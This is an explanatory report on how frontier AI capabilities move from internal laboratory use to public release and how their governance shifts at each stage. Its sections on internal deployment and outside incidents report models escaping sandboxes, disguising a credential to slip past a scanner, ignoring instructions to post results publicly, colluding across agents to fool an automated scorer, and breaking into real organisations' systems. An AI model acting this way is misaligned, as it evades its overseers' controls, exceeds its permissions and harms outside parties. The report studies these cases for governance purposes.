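# How the governance of a frontier AI capability changes when it leaves the laboratory

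## What changes when people outside the laboratory can use a capability

A frontier AI capability is something that only the most advanced AI models can do well, such as finding unknown flaws in software. The companies that train these models, called frontier developers, use it first. At that stage, their own rules determine almost everything, including which employees may work with the model, for what purpose and after which tests. The company then gives other people access, usually a few testers first, then some partners, and eventually anyone who pays. The governance of the capability, meaning all the rules and decisions about its use, changes as access widens. Much of this change happens before or after the publicized launch day.

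### Capability, model and product

A capability is an ability, and a model is the trained network that has it, in practice a very large set of numbers called weights. A product is one or more models offered to customers through an interface, with filters, terms of use and a price. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and published in February, also distinguishes models from products, but calls the products "systems". In its example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

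A company can sell one model as two products with different limits. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 at the same price and described them as the same underlying model. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but a classifier, a separate program that sorts requests, checks what its customers ask. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model by collecting its answers, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity filter, and only a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers could use it. They can therefore use the model's full ability to produce a working attack on a piece of software, while a Fable 5 customer who asks for one gets only what Opus 4.8 will provide.

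Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) gave the same account on launch day, and the arrangement has lasted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports tests and safeguards, calls the September versions "two configurations" of one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the same of the November versions.

There can be more than two kinds of access. In June Anthropic also planned a version for biologists, with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filter on. By November business customers could use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities, even if they were not in the company's verification programme for cybersecurity work, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The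 tool lets those customers use the capability for a particular purpose without giving them open-ended access to the model.

A restricted product can also be a different model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber*, of November 2026, introduces a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes it as a version of OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra, with training for authorised vulnerability research. Test results for Astra therefore cannot be assumed to apply to GPT-6 Cyber, since the extra training may have changed what it can do and how it behaves.

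Fable 5 poses a different problem because testers may not know which model they are testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate it because even professionals could not readily tell whether Fable 5 or the weaker Opus 4.8 had answered. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Anthropic's early figure was under 5% of customer sessions, and the company had said it would tell users whenever a switch occurred. Both rates can be right because benchmark tasks are very different from average customer use. But a score published for Fable 5 may partly or wholly measure Opus 4.8.

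### The usual path outward

A capability typically moves through seven settings, though developers skip some and return to others. It first appears in a model during training, sometimes before anyone has looked for it. Anthropic reports that it never explicitly trained its Mythos-class models to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, but that they outperformed specialised protein models at the task.

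The developer's own staff use the system next. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it, and they expect the most advanced systems to appear there first. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 this way and, by the company's account, did parts of their work about ten times faster. Outside testers then get limited access. For the November pair, the testers were the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, along with METR and Frontier Design.

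Selected partners get access next. In April 2026, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software under the name Project Glasswing. Paying customers generally got access to Fable 5 in June. Other companies then build the model into their own products. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered Fable 5.1 to all its customers on September 1 (AWS, 2026), and any of them can build a service on it. Someone who uses a shop's chatbot may not know which company trained the model behind it.

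The last setting is open weights, where anyone can download the model and run it. Anthropic has not released any Claude model this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall a model after this step and that users can remove its safeguards more easily, which sets the step apart from all the earlier ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore says that assessors should judge an open model by what a well-resourced outsider could get out of it through further training, while they can judge a closed model as its provider runs it, with filters and monitoring. The same measured ability may thus count as dangerous at a lower level in an open model. In the Claude pair, for example, the classifiers are separate programs, so publishing the weights of Fable 5 would in effect publish Mythos 5.

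Stix and colleagues think companies will keep a growing number of their best systems for internal use only, possibly for as long as those systems are in service.

### Two kinds of governance

In this report, research governance means the rules and decisions that apply while only the developer and its testers use a capability. Public governance means the rules, contracts, expectations and public powers that apply once outsiders use the capability or feel its effects. The report uses these terms to compare the two stages. No law uses them in this sense, and statutes draw their own distinctions.

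| | Research governance | Public governance |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The developer's managers, under company policy | The developer still sets most terms; cloud companies, regulators, courts and export authorities can set others |
| Who is exposed? | Mainly staff and testers, but outsiders too if a test goes wrong | Customers, the people they serve, and strangers whose systems someone attacks with the model |
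| What is the evidence? | Internal tests, staff experience, reports from testers the developer chose | All of that, plus records of real use, incidents, complaints and research the developer did not commission |
| Who can object? | Employees, directors and testers, mostly in private | Customers, journalists, legislators and governments, with very unequal power |
| What can the developer undo? | Most things: it can retrain the model, restrict it or shut it down | Access, while the weights stay private; not attacks already made, answers already copied or services that customers have built |

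The right-hand column mostly adds people to the left-hand one. After launch, the developer still decides a great deal, including how sensitive the filters are, but others can now overrule it, as happened with Fable 5 within three days. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 analysis from the British defence and security think tank, reports that on June 12 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both products for every foreign national. The company could not easily comply in a narrower way, so it cut off all customers and restored access later. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a decision made after a public launch changed who could use the model inside the laboratory.

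The table may overstate people's right to object once a capability is public. RUSI complains that under tiered access, in which different groups get different versions, it is unclear who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what recourse people have if they are excluded from a tier. Customers can complain or leave, but that gives them little say in how the tiers are set.

### Why there is no single moment of change

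Access, contracts, dependence and legal duties each begin at different times. In the Claude case, the first partners had access in April, two months before the general public. With the June launch, Anthropic introduced contract terms requiring it to keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days for safety purposes, even when customers used the models through another company's platform. Anthropic also planned to give subscribers Fable 5 at no extra cost for two weeks, then charge them by use until it had enough computing capacity, but the June 12 order interrupted that plan after three days.

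Dependence on a model grows gradually, without anyone formally approving it. A firm writes software that calls a particular model, trains its staff around it and drops the older way of working. This becomes a problem when the model is retired. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page warns that requests to retired models fail and that customers' applications may need updating. It adds that Amazon Bedrock and the version of Google Cloud's service that Google runs set their own retirement dates, so two customers may lose the same model on different days, depending on who sold it to them.

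Governments can examine a model before the public can use it. Under the US executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily let the government preview certain models before any other trusted partner. RUSI notes that the European Union's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act. Once a model is on general sale, months can pass before many businesses depend on it.

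### Three meanings of "public"

People who call a capability public may mean that the public uses it, that it affects the public, or that someone is accountable to the public for it. Often only one or two of these are true.

Most people cannot use Mythos 5.2, but anyone who browses with Firefox has a stake in Mozilla's work with it. Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, as saying that his team had worked with Anthropic all year to harden the browser with successive Claude models, and that the new one roughly doubled its predecessor's results on measures of vulnerability discovery. An attacker with the same model could use it to harm Firefox users. Even a model that never leaves the company can affect people outside it, and Stix and colleagues name security vulnerabilities and the quiet accumulation of power among the possible spill-overs.

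The public uses Fable 5, but Anthropic alone chose to make its filters broad enough to catch harmless questions. Users who could not use it for biology had no body outside the company to appeal to.

Government involvement alone does not fill the gap. RUSI contrasts the EU's powers, which rest on a published statute, with the American preview, which applies to models above a classified threshold. Public officials examine the model in both cases, but outsiders can read the rules and argue that officials have misapplied them only under the EU system. RUSI accepts that frontier models deserve some security attention, but objects to a small group deciding access on terms nobody else can see.

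### Consent and evidence

The move from research to public governance matters partly because outsiders have not agreed to the risk. Employees and testers know that they are handling something unproven. Customers at least accept terms, although they know little beyond what the developer publishes. People who run software that a capable model could break have not agreed to anything. Anthropic writes that it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and that it aims instead to make such methods slow and costly enough to catch. That may be a reasonable standard, but much of the remaining risk falls on people who are not Anthropic's customers, whereas customers are the ones affected when the filter stops a harmless request.

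People who have not consented to a decision about a capability have a claim to be heard, whichever way the decision goes. Their lack of consent does not by itself favour holding the capability back. If Mozilla could not use Mythos, Firefox users would lose protection without having been asked.

The other reason is that wide use reveals effects that no laboratory test shows. Before the June launch, Anthropic ran a bounty programme in which outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial testing window. A thousand customers spend about as many hours with the model in a single hour, and they use it for purposes no tester thought of. Some attacks are also spread over many separate requests that each look harmless, which is one of Anthropic's stated reasons for keeping 30 days of traffic.

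The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a growing consensus among experts and governments that the gap needs closing. Tests often overstate how useful a model will be, and they can also miss dangerous abilities because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Among recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 most often said they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

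Some of the best evidence about a release comes only afterward, from people who are already exposed to it. The developer of a closed model can monitor use and tighten its filters in response. If the weights are open, no one has a full record of what users do, and the developer can't recall the model because of what they discover.

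## How companies govern capabilities that only their staff use

Employees of frontier developers use the most powerful systems for months before release, according to *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Laws in California, New York and the EU have begun to address internal use, but they leave most of it to company policy.

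### What staff do with an unreleased model

Much of the work is writing software. Stix and colleagues note that Google was already producing more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024, and OpenAI's staff use internal models through Codex, the company's coding agent. Staff also use the models for research. One unreleased OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. At Anthropic, Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, according to a critic's list of worries about the company cited in thezvi's October 2026 blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

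Security work is another large use. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers the number typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to attack its own research environment and try to reach the internet from inside it, according to its November 18 post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

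These jobs need access that no company would give an outsider. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 based on the same post, reports that OpenAI's employees can let an internal model use the open internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, and that OpenAI acknowledges this raises the risk. A coding agent that goes wrong at a customer's office damages that customer's files, but inside the developer it may have access to the training code and safety tests of its own successor.

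Some safeguards are also missing at this stage, partly because companies designed them for the public. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in October 2024, it required intensive adversarial testing before general access, but only access controls and monitoring for internal use. This makes some sense, because a company knows who its employees are and can read the logs, and a researcher can't measure how well a model writes attack code if a filter blocks that code. In 2025, Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies used their internal systems with little scrutiny and incomplete guardrails, but said no public evidence supported or contradicted this. There is more evidence now, nearly all of it from the companies.

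### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The company rewrote it in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July 8, when version 3.4 took effect. Two of its four capability thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that significantly help people who have basic technical training, and the other covers models that can replace the scarce specialists needed to make a novel weapon. A third threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that could, if they pursued the wrong goals, make a later catastrophe much more likely through sabotage. The fourth covers automated research and development. None covers cyberattacks, although Anthropic restricts its Mythos models because of their ability to carry them out.

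Anthropic would treat the research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. The second condition is hard to meet because doubling means two years of progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally give a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled rate would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

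The threshold is also hard to apply. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that ruling out an earlier version for Claude Opus 4.6 took more subjective judgement than it would like. In July it narrowed the definition so that the threshold is not crossed if the overall pace of progress holds steady, even if progress would slow down without AI tools.

The main duty for internal models is disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers its public models, plus any internal model it judges to pose significantly greater risks than earlier models from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or automated research. A model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualifies. If Anthropic identifies such a model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

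Those 30 days start when the company makes its own determination, so staff may have used the model for much longer. The rule also doesn't cover weapons, so a jump in biological ability can require Anthropic to publish an analysis when it releases the model, but not while only employees use it. Most protections against misuse, such as classifiers and bounties for outsiders who find jailbreaks, apply to the products that customers use, but controls against theft of the weights matter from the start.

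Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then approve the report and the development or deployment plans that depend on it. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic needs approval from the board and the Trust only if its case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. At least 200 employees see the full text, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. The Trust can ask for an outside review. Otherwise, the policy requires one only when a report covers a model past the research threshold and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk themselves.

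The policy was once stricter. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It now promises to delay if it clearly leads with a model past the research threshold, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong protections of their own. It says it may also pause in other circumstances, and would strongly consider doing so.

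Anthropic does more in practice than this text requires. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review before internal deployment and includes an appendix on how the company monitors internal use. In the report, Anthropic claims that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use. Yet most of the company's formal safeguards begin at release. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on future models, and that it had delayed the full internal deployment of one model.

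Anthropic chose these measures and can drop them. Nathan Calvin, the critic whose list thezvi reproduces, says that the "frontier compliance framework" Anthropic wrote to supplement its policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability: High, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could open unprecedented ones. Under version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, OpenAI may develop a High model but will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, whatever OpenAI plans to do with it afterwards. This development requirement is a firmer rule for the laboratory than anything in Anthropic's policy, but it starts at a much higher level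 of danger.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, describes the duties in more detail. OpenAI must apply security controls when a model reaches High in cybersecurity, and add safeguards against misuse when it deploys the model externally. Large-scale internal deployment "probably" requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour, a qualification that suggests the framework is unclear on this point. The analysis also found that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do if a model reached Critical.

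That omission began to matter on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. Eleven days later it was rewriting the framework, and its new monitoring of models had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). By September 28 OpenAI had gone further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI admits that a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation regulators expect, remains an aspiration, and that it is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

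According to the November post, the most recent description of the process, OpenAI separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model needs a safety review to advance from one to the next. During research, the company relies on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments with no live internet connection. Once employees use the model for practical work, OpenAI depends more on the model's good behaviour and on monitoring, which now covers every internal deployment that uses tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* adds that the monitoring covers all internal Codex traffic.

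It is less clear who signs off. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. In November OpenAI wrote that this group "may" review its determinations and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, which leaves open how often either does. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

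In September 2025, the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework extended the company's safety case reviews from external launches to large-scale internal deployments. The extension covers only models that reach its thresholds for machine-learning research, which it calls critical capability levels. Google DeepMind and OpenAI thus both pay particular attention to the scale of internal use. Lighter requirements are reasonable for trials with a small number of employees, which are easier to watch, but OpenAI had problems during limited internal use in 2026.

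### A model that OpenAI took away from its own staff

The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some employees access under monitoring, then withdrew the model, changed it and restored access. The company described this in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026).

The trouble arose because the model often kept trying when it hit a barrier in its sandbox, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. In one test it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which call for posting results to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent about an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox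 and then posted its work on GitHub.

In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected a login credential in the attempt and blocked it. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program was running, so the whole string never passed through the scanner. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI's controls checked actions one at a time, and each of these steps could look acceptable on its own.

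After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal deployment. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to be better at remembering its instructions over long sessions, which it had done poorly. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session and can halt it and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Before restoring access, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

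I would not take too much comfort from "low severity".

In one of the missed actions, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, which did no harm only because it timed out. In another, the model explored machines under its user's account and tried and failed to enter other employees' machines. The replay was also a weak test, because OpenAI notes that the model does not always repeat the same misbehaviour.

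OpenAI does not say who ordered the pause, when it began, or who decided to restore access. No capability threshold seems to have forced the pause. The company's existing tests had missed the behaviour, and someone decided that what staff were seeing was serious enough to justify a pause. Outsiders got the company's account on July 20, several weeks after employees had regained limited access.

Some outsiders had learned of the results earlier. OpenAI quickly closed its GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen and used the method, and six later record entries cite it. One contestant was Claude Opus 4.7, a rival model that another company was testing on the same contest. The leak was harmless and even useful, but OpenAI could not undo it.

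### The argument for separate rules

Stix and colleagues had argued more than a year earlier that internal deployment needs its own governance. Their argument starts with researchers, whose labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company. A company that can automate that labour extends its lead over competitors, and it may then prefer to keep its best system to itself. Governments, meanwhile, concentrate on what companies release.

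Using AI systems only inside a company could create two dangers. The first is that the company assigns AI research to a scheming system, one that covertly pursues its own goals, and the system gains access and resources without being detected. The second is that the system does what its owners want, and the company gains enough power unobserved to disrupt democratic institutions. The first danger depends on the model having hidden aims, which is disputed and hard to test, while the second requires only that the company have a large enough lead.

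They also look to other industries. People who work with dangerous pathogens, new chemicals or new pesticides face risk assessments and limits on access before there is a product to sell. From these precedents Stix and colleagues derive five proposals:

- Companies should extend their safety policies to internal deployment and test for scheming before staff use a system.
- Written usage policies should set out who may use it and for what, with tiers of access.
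- A technical team and an oversight board should supervise internal deployment decisions.
- Cleared staff and relevant government agencies should receive a system card before internal deployment begins.
- Companies and governments should plan together for emergencies.

They suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in return for the information. Companies have since adopted parts of the first three proposals through reviews before internal use and closer monitoring. They have done less about disclosure. For example, Anthropic's 30-day analysis can arrive well after the work has started.

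The companies' most obvious reason for holding back is the need for secrecy. Describing an unreleased model reveals to competitors what is coming, and describing its weaknesses may help an attacker. Anthropic allows itself to redact Risk Reports for both reasons, and in July it stopped promising the unredacted text to all regular staff because some material was too sensitive. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they are weaker objections to the proposal by Stix and colleagues to send the sensitive parts only to people with clearance.

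Delay also has drawbacks. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading US companies. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that developers now need to slow down enough to steer safely, though he still rejects a full stop. The competitive argument is strongest against one company restricting itself alone. It would mostly not apply to a rule that bound every leading developer, at least within one country.

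OpenAI's case supports a third objection, that companies learn how to make their models safe by using them. The company argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so it needs a small, monitored deployment that it can stop. The long-horizon model is evidence for this, because a system card written before its first internal use would have relied on the tests that missed the problem. A rule that required complete evidence before staff could use a model would therefore be impossible to meet. But the argument depends on the deployment being limited, monitored and reversible, and a rule could require all three. OpenAI also added the new monitor only after the failures, when the model had already got out of its sandbox.

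### Telling outsiders what is running inside

The IAPS proposal for risk reports is narrower than the framework of Stix and colleagues, and probably easier to adopt. It recommends that whenever a developer internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, the developer write a report arguing why the model is safe to deploy. To limit the work, the report can generally concentrate on the most capable or most dangerous internal model. Developers would share indicators about insider threats, such as an employee misusing the model, mainly with regulators, in confidence. Delaney presents the format as a single standard for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, so that a company need not write three different reports.

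What triggers a report matters more than its format. Under this proposal, a large gain in capability is enough to require one, so Mythos Preview, which was much better at finding software flaws, would have needed a report when Anthropic's staff began using it. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company would first have had to determine that the model posed significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. If it had decided that on the first day, the 30-day limit would have expired before the six weeks were over. If it had seen only a cybersecurity risk, the rule would not have applied. A weakness of the institute's version is that the developer still judges what counts as "substantially" more capable.

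A company's report about itself also needs someone to check it. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments cover models during training and internal use. Apollo, where Stix and several co-authors worked when they published their paper, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. One of the claims it will examine is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

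The assessors have far less access than employees do, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

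## When models still under test affect outsiders

A capability can harm outsiders before its developer has offered it to anyone. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or using internally gained access to other people's computers without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describe two of the main cases. Australians learned of the third from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's *Press conference* (2026) in New York.

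| | Hugging Face | Three unnamed organisations | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | July 11–13 | From April | June 18 |
| Models | OpenAI research model never meant for release; GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic research model | Internal OpenAI model |
| What the models were doing | Cybersecurity test | Cybersecurity tests | Internet research for OpenAI's own staff |
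| Developer told those affected | July 20 | July 27 | September 10 |
| Public disclosure | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | July 30 | September 24, by the prime minister |
| Investigators | OpenAI with CrowdStrike; METR with Redwood Research | Anthropic with its test contractor, Irregular | Australian government agencies |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was measuring how well its agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that customers' models have and relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got out of the sandboxes, and some searched other companies' systems for help with their tasks.

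The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. It told the public five days before OpenAI did, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security team did not notice suspicious activity until July 19.

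OpenAI could have noticed earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a run of the same cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrative control of it. The company made repairs and resumed testing on July 7. By the next day agents were on the internet again. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

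OpenAI brought in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, who spent six days on its premises studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

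OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Its remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and the planned remedies, and it did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why the June run continued.

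### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems in six of them. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told Claude that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, Claude did have access.

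Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued after recognising that the company was real. In another run, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that was available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but concedes that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

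The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the incidents. Without the search they might never have found out. The earliest incidents date from April, so some notices came nearly three months or more after the incident.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the portal publishes figures on its spending. Albanese said that on June 18, OpenAI's research team was using an internal model to study public spending on medicine. The portal repeatedly blocked the model's requests, but the model found a way around the blocks, opened public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. Albanese said investigators did not believe it had accessed any personal information.

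OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, in an email to a public mailbox. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, took five days to alert the national cyber security centre, and Albanese heard about it the following weekend. He told Sam Altman that the delay and the way OpenAI had notified the government were unacceptable.

Some of the delay may have come before OpenAI knew. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news story and so a weak source, dates OpenAI's discovery to August. If so, the company still took at least ten days to send the email. The same article says three government websites were involved, whereas Albanese named one portal in September and said investigators were still checking for others.

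### The pauses and the political response

Both companies stopped some of their work without being ordered to. OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and delayed training runs. On August 18 it announced that it had paused training for two weeks, but told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). The company was also preparing for the more capable Astra. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), also reports a temporary halt in training and a reorganisation.

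The National (2026) reported that US Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, called for regular independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. But his company's report to law enforcement raised the question of who is liable when a model under test breaks into someone's servers, and neither firm could settle that alone.

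Australia's response went further, though its plans for regulation came before the incident was known. Albanese had announced in July that a bill on national AI standards would reach parliament in early 2027, as Information Age reported at the time. Parliament appointed its Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on August 20, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe the planned regulator as a response to the breach. The breach did add a concrete case for compulsory incident reporting.

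Albanese referred the incident to the committee and set up a taskforce, led by his department, to conduct a Rapid Review. Members of parliament questioned OpenAI at a committee hearing in October. On November 10 the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

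The review recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. It also recommends exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses, and considering criminal penalties, including a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent.

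The same day, the government announced that it would legislate for frontier developers operating in Australia and create a regulator to enforce the rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, sets out the proposed duties. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment;
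- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- adapt as standards change.

The first duty would apply before release. The government has not yet defined a frontier company, a reportable incident or "rapidly". Piper Alderman expects reporting to extend beyond the data breaches that conventional notification rules cover.

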